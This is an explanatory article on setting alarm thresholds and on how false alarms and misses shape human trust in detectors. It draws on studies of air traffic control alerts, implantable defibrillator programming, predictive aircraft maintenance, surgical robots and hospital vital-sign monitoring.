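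But the calculation covers all the alarms together, so passing it doesn't mean that the threshold is in the best place. An alarm that only just crosses the threshold is less likely to be right than the average alarm. In the Icelandic results, adding a neural network as a second check removed 18 false alarms but also one hit. If a justified alert does ten times as much good as a false one does harm, both the alerts and the second check are worth having. At thirty times, the alerts are still worth having, but the check does more harm than good.

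The requirement also rises if many hits make no difference. Only 22% of the readback errors in the recordings went uncorrected. If the same was true of the errors the detector caught, about 16 of its 216 alarms flagged an error that nobody would otherwise have corrected. If the other 200 only took up the controller's time, a useful alert would have to do about 13 times as much good as a useless one does harm. That requirement may still be easy to meet for wrong flight levels, but probably not for wrong radio frequencies.

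### The hidden costs of a false alarm

All these results depend on *C*, which is easy to underestimate. A glance at a screen takes a second or two, but the controller also has to interrupt another task and then return to it. An unnecessary response can also make work for others. When a pilot circles an airport because of a false warning of wind shear (a sudden change in wind), the controllers have to fit that aircraft back into the traffic. Swets and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the devices seriously distracted pilots and controllers.

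A needless response may also cause direct harm. Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* treats the repair of a healthy aircraft part mainly as a waste of money, but adds that unnecessary maintenance can speed up wear and gives mechanics another chance to make a mistake. A false alarm can also make people slower to respond to the next alarm, which may be real, and this harm doesn't appear in the record of the false alarm.

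#### Needless calls for a surgeon

Another easily overlooked harm of a false alarm is that the person who responds to it is not watching something else. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) include this harm in the rule for their detector. Their surgical robot pulls soft tissue into a required shape. Five neural networks each output a movement, and the detector tracks how much the five movements differ. If the difference doesn't shrink enough after the first step, the detector predicts that the robot will fail and alerts a person to take over by remote control.

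A needless request takes up the time of an expert who might be needed by another patient or robot. The researchers therefore want a threshold that minimises

misses + *q* × false alarms

where *q* is the probability that a needless request leads to a failure somewhere else. Both terms count failures, so there is no need to put a price on a surgeon's time. In this rule, *C* is simply *q* times the cost of a failure.

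The paper gives no value for *q*, but you can see from its results how much *q* matters. In 40 trials on chicken and beef tissue, the robot would have failed 21 times without help. The researchers tried one threshold for disagreement about position, another for rotation, and a version that asked for help if either was crossed.

| Request for help based on | Failures missed (of 21) | Needless requests (of 19) |
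|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 2 | 8 |
| Either | 1 | 9 |

Using either signal instead of position alone catches one more failure but adds five needless requests. Using either signal is better only if fewer than one needless request in five causes a failure elsewhere. That is probably true, but the trials were unusually favourable to a sensitive detector because the robot failed so often. If the robot failed in only 1% of tasks and the other rates stayed the same, each additional failure caught would come with about 550 more needless requests. An expert called away that often might well miss something. The difference between the two versions depends on a single trial, so these numbers only illustrate the calculation.

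Thompson and colleagues report that human help raised the success rate from 47.5% to 95%. That figure covers only the tissue in front of the robot. It excludes any failure that a needless request for help might cause elsewhere, although the rule they set out to follow includes such failures.

The best threshold didn't carry over reliably to a new task either. When a person controlled one robot arm and the software controlled the other, the position signal led to seven requests for help in ten trials, only one of them necessary. The rotation signal led to one request, which was correct.

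#### False alerts in aircraft maintenance

Airlines face a similar problem with predictive maintenance, in which software searches flight data for signs that a part will soon fail. In 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were changing their strategies to balance accuracy against risk.

In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice recommend setting a minimum performance for each alert, based on costs, before developing it. They also warn that keeping alerts past their useful life can lead to "operator fatigue and distrust".

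One of their examples is a valve that controls cooling air on the 737 MAX. The valve failed mainly because its seal tore, and Boeing developed an alert for the early signs of a tear. The supplier then modified the valve so that it failed much less often. Modified valves have almost no torn seals to detect, so Boeing is suppressing the alert for airlines that report having made the change. Even if the software were still as good at detecting a torn seal, the chance that an alert was correct would fall below the break-even probability.

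Checking every alert against repair records takes a lot of work, and Boeing's catalogue contains thousands of alert types. Sindewald and colleagues therefore suggest looking first at how often airlines act on each type and how often they reject it or let it expire. Engineers would then measure the predictive value and detection rate of only the types that do worst. This is a practical way to find alerts that waste people's time, but it would miss an alert that airlines trust and shouldn't. It can also make a good alert look bad, for example when an airline can't act on it because it has no spare part. Sindewald and colleagues say reviewers should allow for this.

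### The precautionary argument

Designers of safety systems often prefer a low alarm threshold on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A missed error can be catastrophic.
2. A false alarm causes only friction, such as a delay or a wasted inspection.
3. A lower threshold turns some misses into hits, at the price of more false alarms.
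4. Preventing a catastrophe is worth all the friction that the extra false alarms cause.

The threshold should therefore be low. This agrees with the expected-cost rule, because the break-even probability is close to zero when *C* is tiny compared with *B*.

The first premise is true of many detectors, but it describes the worst case, while *B* is an average, and some missed errors do no harm or are caught in time by someone else. The third premise follows from how thresholds work, as long as people keep responding to the alarms.

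The fourth premise is harder to judge because false alarms can cause enormous disruption when real errors are rare. In an example from Swets and colleagues, cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that a low threshold for raising an alarm produces "an unworkable number of false positives", even though weighing lives against dollars seems to favour a low threshold. As an invented example, suppose that one wing in 10,000 has a crack, and that an inspection finds 90% of cracks and wrongly flags 5% of sound wings. Airlines would then ground about 555 sound aircraft for every cracked one.

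That ratio doesn't refute the argument by itself. If a crack were likely to bring down a full airliner before the next inspection, 555 needless groundings might be justified. But each grounding does more harm once the hangars are full and the inspectors have no time left, because each additional false alarm then delays work on an aircraft that may have a real fault. False alarms then carry a risk to life, so the second premise is no longer true.

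### Testing the second premise on defibrillators

Implantable defibrillators (ICDs) provide a rare direct test of the second premise. Surgeons place them in patients at risk of sudden death from a dangerously fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers. An ICD monitors the heartbeat and responds automatically with a shock or a burst of rapid pacing that may restore a normal rhythm. Doctors can set the heart rate that triggers a response and how long the device waits before responding. A high rate or a long wait acts as a strict alarm threshold.

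*Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts that for years doctors believed preventing sudden death required fast detection and low rate thresholds. They knew these settings caused more unnecessary shocks, but thought any delay in treating a real arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) was more dangerous.

Evidence already suggested that unnecessary shocks did harm beyond causing pain. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, in which patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death. More than 80% of those shocks were responses to fast rhythms from the upper chambers of the heart, which the devices were not supposed to treat. A shock can weaken the heart muscle, set off a new arrhythmia or lead to a blood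 clot. But patients with many fast rhythms may already be sicker, so this comparison could not establish that the shocks caused the higher risk.

#### The MADIT-RIT trial

The MADIT-RIT trial avoided this problem by assigning the settings at random. It enrolled about 1,500 patients who had an ICD as a precaution, some with a model that also coordinates the heartbeat. According to the American College of Cardiology's *MADIT-RIT* (2012), the trial ran at 98 centres and followed patients for an average of 1.4 years. The therapy figures in the following table cover both shocks and pacing, and come from the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012).

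| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate that triggers therapy | 170 beats a minute or more | 200 or more | 170 or more |
| Wait before therapy | Short | 2.5 seconds | 60 seconds at 170 to 199, 12 seconds at 200 to 249 |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Patients with appropriate therapy | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| Risk of death compared with conventional | | 55% lower | 44% lower |

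The stricter settings cut inappropriate therapy by more than 70%, and fewer patients died. Fainting was equally common in all three groups, according to BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013). These results are evidence against the precautionary argument, under which missed arrhythmias should have led to more deaths or at least more fainting.

Appropriate therapy, meaning treatment of genuine arrhythmias, also fell sharply with the stricter settings, and the patients were no worse off. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower arrhythmias end by themselves. On this reading, many of the hits under the conventional settings were nuisance alarms. Doctors had overestimated the benefit of a hit as well as underestimating the harm of a false alarm.

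Deaths are an especially useful measure here because they include harm from both kinds of mistake. A patient who dies because the device waited too long counts the same as one who dies from an unnecessary shock. The investigators could therefore compare the settings without estimating *B* and *C* separately.

The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on therapy. Only 71 patients died, according to *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*. The 95% confidence interval for the high-rate group runs from a 15% to a 76% reduction in the risk of death. For the delayed group it runs from a 70% reduction to a 2% increase, so that result could be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology called the findings "hypothesis generating". Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial.

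It is also unclear why fewer patients died. In the follow-up analysis, patients who received appropriate shocks had about six times the risk of death, but this may reflect the condition of their hearts more than the effect of the shocks. The analysis also linked inappropriate therapy to a higher risk, but found no such link for appropriate pacing. Even after the researchers accounted for the therapies, the risk was twice as high with conventional settings as with high-rate settings, so unnecessary therapy may explain only part of the difference.

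#### What doctors did next

The cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" in an editorial on the trial, which Stuart quotes in the 2012 news report *AHA*. He accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias, but expected more patients to survive overall.

A 2019 review, *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, recommends either of the stricter MADIT-RIT settings or the settings from another trial, ADVANCE III. By 2026, *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* described higher rate cutoffs and longer detection times as modern practice.

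Some doctors have set the threshold even higher. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices responded only to heart rates above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of the patients received inappropriate therapy each year, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, so it can't show that 220 is better than 200. At some point a higher threshold must begin to cause deaths, since a device that never responded would be useless.

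### When a low threshold is right

The defibrillator trial doesn't show that thresholds should generally be high, because an ICD's false alarm delivers a shock to the heart, which is far more harmful than a warning light on a screen. The precautionary argument holds when an unnecessary response has only minor consequences, including its effects on other work and on later alarms. Discarding a pint of donated blood meets this condition as long as there is enough blood. So does an alert that a person can check and dismiss in a moment, if such alerts are infrequent.

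The response must also make a real difference when the error is present. A low threshold achieves little if the alarm comes too late, or if most of the problems it finds would have gone away by themselves. Responders must also have time to deal with all the alarms.

If acting on a false alarm can kill, as missing a real one can, the advice to err on the side of safety does not settle whether to act. For example, a defibrillator could shock someone who does not need it, or a car could brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. Someone then has to compare the two dangers, preferably using data on what happens at different alarm thresholds.

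### When people disagree about the costs

The expected-cost rule uses only the ratio of *B* to *C*, so people who disagree about the two values can still apply it if they agree on the ratio. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* makes the related point that a single threshold probability can replace separate values for all four outcomes. A committee could ask how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more error, without deciding what a life or an hour of delay is worth.

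People who disagree about how much harm false alarms do can still agree on whether an alarm is worth seeing. Suppose one controller thinks a justified readback alert does 4 times as much good as a false one does harm, and another thinks it does 19 times as much. The first breaks even when an alert has a 20% chance of being right, and the second at 5%. If an alarm has a 33% chance of being right, both should want to see it. They would disagree only about alarms with a probability between 5% and 20%, so they could limit their discussion to those.

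When the same person receives both the benefit and the harm of acting, that person's values can determine whether to act. Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the threshold formula with a number that represents how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Doubling that number doubles the threshold, so if a patient who weighs them equally should accept treatment at a 10% probability of disease, one who gives the harms of treatment twice the weight should wait for 20%. Two patients with the same test result can therefore make different choices and both be right.

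Deciding whether acting on an alarm does more good than harm is harder when the harms and benefits fall on different people. If a car won't start because its system misclassifies a sober driver as drunk, the driver bears the harm, while much of the technology's benefit goes to other people on the road. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a similar trade-off in algorithms that classify air passengers as dangerous or not. However accurate the algorithm, any usable threshold will either miss some dangerous passengers or subject some harmless ones to extra screening. The expected-cost rule can show that a threshold does more good than harm in total, but not that it treats the harmless passengers fairly.

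One approach is to set a limit on the false-alarm rate, then catch as many errors as possible within it. Swets and colleagues describe this as an option when people can say what rate they would find intolerable. It avoids comparing the harm from false alarms and the harm from missed errors on one scale, though the choice of limit still implies a judgement about them. It can also protect individuals better than an average can, if the limit applies to each group of people and not just to the population as a whole.

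The person who chooses the threshold may have an interest in the outcome. A manufacturer is likely to face more blame for a crash that its alarm missed than for a thousand false alarms, which pilots and airlines have to deal with. In 2000, Swets and colleagues wrote that nobody had forced the makers of cockpit alarms to consider the false-alarm rate when they set their thresholds. Sindewald and colleagues likewise observe that the parties in aircraft maintenance may have different priorities. They propose that a board that includes representatives of maintenance workers should decide when to retire an alert.

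## How false alarms and misses change what people do

People adjust to the detector they work with, but the break-even calculation treats their response to an alarm as fixed. After enough false alarms, a controller may respond more slowly or stop responding. A controller who has seen enough misses may keep checking the radar even when the software is silent, in which case the software saves no effort. Two detectors that make the same number of mistakes can therefore lead to very different results, depending on how many are false alarms and how many are misses.

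### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer at Tel Aviv University, distinguished two ways of depending on a detector. *Compliance* is the tendency to respond when an alarm sounds. *Reliance* is the tendency to assume all is well when none does. A driver who brakes at every collision warning is compliant, and one who looks away from the road because no warning has sounded is reliant.

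In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right (the predictive value), and reliance should depend on how often silences are right. The two rates can be very different for the same detector. Only a third of the Icelandic readback detector's alarms were right, but more than 99% of its silences were, so a controller using it would have good reason to check an alarm before acting on it and little reason to check a silence.

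On Meyer's analysis, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they make alarms less trustworthy but hardly affect trust in silences. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they mainly make silences less trustworthy. When compliance is low, people respond to real errors late or not at all. When reliance is low, they have less attention for other work because they go back to watching the raw data themselves, such as the gauge or radar picture.

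*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation (Schuler, 2024), pooled earlier experiments and found that, on average, the more often alarms were right, the more often people followed them without checking. The same held for silences, with a slightly stronger link (a regression coefficient of 0.89, against 0.74 for alarms). People checked the raw data more often when the detector performed worse.

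### Testing whether the two are independent

If compliance and reliance were fully independent, a detector that gave many false alarms but never missed an error would not change reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this on 32 students at the University of Illinois in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007).

Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while also watching a gauge, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge's value left the permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Each trial lasted 30 seconds. One group had no aid, and the other three groups each had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. The other two were right in 60% of trials, and one made only false alarms while the other made only misses. The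 students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged (of 40) | | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms (of 40 trials without a failure) | | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to respond after a correct alarm | | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

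The last row gives the distance between the two bell curves of signal detection theory, in standard deviations, so higher is better.

Misses had the effect Meyer's analysis predicts. Students responded to this aid's alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid did, so their compliance was intact. But they didn't trust the aid when it was silent, and they watched the gauge so closely that they overlooked only 5% of the failures the aid missed. Their tracking suffered, with an average error of 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid.

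False alarms reduced compliance, also as predicted. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as those with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms, and they were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Unexpectedly, their tracking error in the seconds before any alarm averaged 243, far worse than with the perfect aid. False alarms had apparently reduced reliance too.

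Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The frequent alarms may have been disruptive. False alarms may also have made students distrust the aid in general, because they are more noticeable than misses. Or students may have read the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. Preparing this way would have been sensible, since the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and it would not show that anyone distrusted the silences. But Dixon and colleagues point out, as evidence against this third explanation, that the students responded more slowly, not faster.

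They conclude that false alarms damage performance more than misses do. This result comes from an experiment in which a false alarm came almost once a minute and a missed failure had no serious consequences. It does not show that false alarms are worse than misses in a cockpit, where the expected-cost rule may give a single miss far more weight.

### Where pilots looked

Slow responses suggest that people are checking an alarm, but eye tracking can show it more directly. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked the gaze of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets on the ground and watch gauges for ten system failures. Again, one group had no aid, one had a perfect aid and two had aids that the researchers rated 60% reliable. One of these aids gave three false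 alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when not busy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to respond, when not busy | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
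| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay runs from the alert to the first look, or from the failure itself in the group with no aid. Busy pilots whose aid gave false alarms waited 16 seconds after an alert before looking, then studied the gauges for several more seconds before responding. They detected only 42% of the failures, although the aid missed just one in ten. Three false alarms and a warning to expect them were enough to cause this. Each group had about ten pilots, and each pilot faced only a few failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

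Changing the balance between false alarms and misses can reverse the effect on the other task. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), student pilots performed a tracking task while a traffic display warned them of possible collisions. In the first experiment, a simple on-off alert made ten false alarms and ten misses for every 80 aircraft. In the second, the researchers lowered the alert's threshold, which gave 16 false alarms and four misses. Compliance fell, as expected, but tracking improved.

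According to Wickens and Colcombe, a detector with a lower threshold misses less, so people can ignore the raw data while it is silent, but it also interrupts them more often. The benefit of fewer misses apparently outweighed the interruptions in their second experiment, but it did not in the gauge experiment, where the aid sounded in nine trials out of ten.

### Is a detector below 70% worse than none?

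Some of the students and pilots would have done better with no aid. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon proposed that, in general, a detector that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than none. Researchers still cite this limit. Wickens and Dixon based it on 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They counted 20 studies, but in *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues counted only 16 that met Wickens and Dixon's criteria.

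*Reliability* in this work means accuracy, the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly.

Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 because people also did significantly better than with another aid that had itself improved performance, or −2 because they also did significantly worse than with another aid that had itself worsened performance. The straight line Wickens and Dixon fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

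Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. Instead of scores, they used the size of the difference in standard deviations, because whether a difference is statistically significant depends partly on the number of participants. Their line was

effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This crosses zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure. But the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability explains only about a quarter of the variation between the comparisons. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and without them there would be no crossing point. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks, and one was the gauge experiment described above.

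#### Why the limit does not carry over

Accuracy depends heavily on the base rate, so even a better estimate would not make 70% a universal cut-off. On the Icelandic recordings, for example, a detector that never sounded an alarm would be well over 70% accurate.

Rein and colleagues ran into the same problem when evaluating an FAA program that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The program's accuracy was well above their limit if they counted every pair of aircraft that came fairly near each other and that the program correctly did not flag. If they left out all such pairs, its accuracy fell below even the bottom of their confidence interval. They suggest asking controllers which pairs should count. They also looked for a limit based on predictive value, which doesn't depend on the number of pairs correctly left unflagged, but found no reliable relationship between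 predictive value and performance in the studies they had.

A false alarm and a miss also lower accuracy by the same amount. Both imperfect aids in the gauge experiment were 60% accurate, but only the one with false alarms clearly made students worse at detecting failures than having no aid.

Whether an aid helps also depends on workload. When the drone pilots were not busy, even the 60% aids helped. Every pilot caught every failure, but the aided pilots responded in about half the time. When the pilots were busy, those with the same aids did far worse than the unaided group. If 70% were a fixed limit, the aids should have done harm in both conditions.

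Another factor is how well the person would do alone. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students a quality-control task and set its difficulty so that an unaided person would be right about 80% of the time. Half of the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, so it could have improved on their own judgement. The others had one that was right only 70% of the time, less often than they would be alone, though it would still have been an improvement for someone who managed only 60%.

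The students relied too little on the better aid and still used the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid but did not stop them from using the worse one. This helps to explain how an aid can be worse than none. A poor detector wastes people's time and attention even if they ignore it, and it also makes their decisions worse if they give it more weight than their own, better judgement.

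Finally, Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the raw data the aid used. Their limit therefore can't be assumed to hold for a smoke detector in a locked storeroom, where people would have no information without the alarm, however unreliable it is.

### The cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue

The *cry-wolf effect* is the loss of compliance that follows repeated false alarms, with people responding late or not at all. *Alarm fatigue* is a broader term, common in hospitals, for staff becoming less sensitive to alarms because there are so many. It includes the effect of nuisance alarms.

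Average response rates can hide large differences between people. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students flew a simulated drone while an aid warned them of people in the drone's photographs. The aid's alarms were right 70% of the time. Students followed 29% of the alarms without checking the photographs in the first quarter of the session and 54% in the last quarter. By then, about 15 students followed nearly every alarm unchecked and about as many followed almost none, so the rising average doesn't show that students were gradually matching their responses to the aid's performance.

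People are more likely to respond to every alarm when they cannot check it. Schuler and Yang cite a 2003 review by Bliss that found this pattern in earlier laboratory experiments. Giving staff access to the raw data therefore lets them reject false alarms but also gives them a reason to delay.

#### Continuous monitoring on hospital wards

Nurses on general wards usually measure vital signs every four to six hours, which takes about five minutes each time. A wearable sensor can measure them continuously and so may catch a deterioration that starts between rounds. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. They found that the devices consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier but had mixed effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care.

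The review identified several problems for nurses, including alarm overload, duplicate record-keeping and the work of introducing the devices. According to Shaw and colleagues, alert fatigue affects nurses' professional judgement and their trust in the technology as well as their workload. It may be one reason why earlier recognition did not always lead to better outcomes. But a scoping review maps the available research without grading its quality, so this one can't establish how much of the problem alarms caused.

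A false-alarm rate that is harmless for occasional checks can be unmanageable for continuous monitoring. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 normal readings. If nurses took readings every four hours, there would be 180 a day and a false alarm about every five or six days. If a sensor took a reading every minute, there would be 43,200 a day and about 43 false alarms. Real false alarms would come in clusters, since a loose sensor gives one bad reading after another, and a designer could reduce their number by requiring an abnormal reading to last for some time before the alarm sounds.

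### Controllers who kept responding

If false alarms always undermined compliance, compliance should be especially poor in air traffic control. The FAA's conflict alert, which warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close, is often wrong or unnecessary. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route airspace were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a 2007 FAA study, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

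Many conflict alerts called for no action, so a missing response does not prove that controllers had stopped paying attention. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to look at the real alerts separately. Wickens, Rice and colleagues did this in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), using radar data on 495 conflict alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that controllers there ignored real alerts or responded to them later. A conference version covering five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that aircraft lost their required separation no more often where false alerts were more common.

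The main reason seems to be that controllers often saw the conflict coming and changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Watching the traffic is their main job, whereas the students in the gauge experiment had to read a difficult instrument while doing something else. A controller who has already acted can safely ignore the alert, whether it is right or wrong.

This is good evidence that frequent false alerts need not lead people to ignore real ones. But even at the best centre, 28% of alerts were false, so the study couldn't compare controllers who were used to false alerts with controllers who hardly ever saw one. If the first few false alarms do most of the harm, as the drone experiment suggests they might, comparing centres at 28% and 58% would not show it.

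False alarm rates can also be much higher than in those centres. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the software displayed a single aircraft twice because its radar and satellite-based positions did not line up, so it appeared to be two aircraft in conflict.

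Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% simply suppressed it. No incident resulted, perhaps because controllers had other, more accurate alerts to help them anticipate conflicts. But there were only two valid alerts in 11 months, so suppressing alerts had little chance to cause an incident. The controllers had learned that this alarm was almost never right, which is a different problem from having too many alarms, since there was only about one a day.

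### Mixed results with drivers

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) ran two experiments in which licensed drivers watched short dashcam videos and reported hazards as quickly as they could. In the first, every video contained a hazard, but the warning beep sometimes came too early, too late or not at all. The beeps helped despite these faults. On average, drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began when the beep came half a second early, 289 milliseconds after when the beep and hazard began together, and later still when there was no beep.

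The second experiment added videos without a hazard, so that a beep could be a false alarm. Beeps were right 80% of the time for one group of drivers and 50% of the time for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps, even though the 80% beeps were informative. The 50% beeps carried no information, because half of the videos contained a hazard, so it made sense to ignore them.

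The result fits the cry-wolf effect, but other explanations are possible. Hazards were also less common in the second experiment, and drivers located them correctly about 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The drivers only had to watch the road, and a warning is probably most useful to a distracted driver. Song and Wolfe also point out that their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms per session, compared with eight or fewer in several simulator studies where compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate.

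Evidence from real roads is more encouraging. Song and Wolfe cite two analyses of police-reported crashes that found lower crash rates in cars with forward-collision warnings. Most such warnings do not involve a near-collision, so these systems seem to help despite many unneeded alarms. However, everyday drivers may go days between warnings, while participants in a laboratory session get dozens in an hour.

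### Checking less as the detector improves

When a detector rarely makes mistakes, people who have seen it work correctly for months stop watching the raw data, and then nobody notices when it misses something. Researchers call this *complacency*, which means monitoring a system less than its actual reliability warrants.

It makes sense for people to check somewhat less. In the Icelandic recordings, a controller would have had to review about 124 exchanges that the detector had not flagged to find one missed error. If the detector missed a tenth as many errors, the controller would have to review about 1,240. Few people would keep that up, and the time might be better spent on other traffic.

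But this reduction in checking can cancel out an improvement in the detector. Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 errors, and people who know its weaknesses find half of the other 200. Then 100 errors get through. A better detector catches 900, but people now trust it and stop checking, so 100 errors still get through. Safety improves only if the number of errors the detector misses falls by more than the number people catch. A detector that caught 950 would be safer even with no human checking, because only 50 errors would get through.

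Experiments show that people check less when they have an aid, and that the drop can begin within a single session. The drone pilots with a perfect aid spent 6% of their time looking at the gauges, less than half as much as those with no aid. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, the aid missed 11 of the 32 threats, yet the number of students who accepted nearly every silence without checking rose from 8 to 20 of the 41 over the session.

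Those students may not have been complacent. They could earn up to ten points in each trial for tracking but only five for detecting threats. As they checked less, their tracking scores rose and their detection scores stayed about the same, so checking less may have been a good decision. To call someone complacent, we have to judge how much checking would have been right, which depends on how serious a miss would be and what else the person has to do. After an accident, people can easily conclude that the operator should have checked, even if checking every time would have been impractical.

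### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency and automation bias can lead to different mistakes, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes them by how a machine first fails after a long run of correct performance. The paper attributes the mistake to complacency when the machine fails to give advice and the person overlooks the problem, and to automation bias when the machine gives wrong advice and the person follows it.

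With a detector, complacency is too much reliance, and automation bias often appears as too much compliance. A nurse who doesn't notice a patient getting worse because the monitor is silent may be complacent. A nurse who responds to the monitor's false report of a dangerously low heart rate, although the patient is sitting up and talking and has a normal pulse, shows automation bias. Reminding staff to look at their patients might help the first nurse, but it is less likely to help the second, who has already seen the evidence and given it too little weight.

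## Whether a human check corrects the detector

A common response to an imperfect detector is to have a person check its results. The person may catch errors that the detector misses or dismiss its false alarms. How much this helps depends on which cases the person sees and whether the person and the detector fail on the same ones.

### Checking in parallel and in series

In a *parallel* check, the person and the detector both examine every case, and either can catch an error. For example, an air traffic controller listens to every readback while software also checks them. In a *series* check, the person sees only the cases that the detector has flagged and decides which alarms are real, as when a school guard searches only the bags that a scanner flags.

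As before, *d* is the detector's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. Write *h* and *k* for the same two rates in the person. If the two fail independently, their joint rates are:

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*) | 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *k*) |
| Series | *d* × *h* | *f* × *k* |

In parallel, an error gets through only if both miss it, so the two miss rates multiply. In series, a case counts as an error only if both flag it, so the detection rates multiply and so do the false-alarm rates. Here is an invented example in which 4% of cases contain an error:

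| | Person alone | Detector alone | Parallel | Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 70% | 94% | 56% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Alarms that are right | 40% | 23% | 21% | 82% |

A series check, in which a person reviews only the cases the detector flags, can remove nearly all the false alarms. It can't correct the detector's misses, because the person never sees them, and it adds new misses when the person dismisses a correct alarm. A parallel check, in which the person and the detector each review every case, catches more errors than either would alone but adds the person's false alarms to the detector's.

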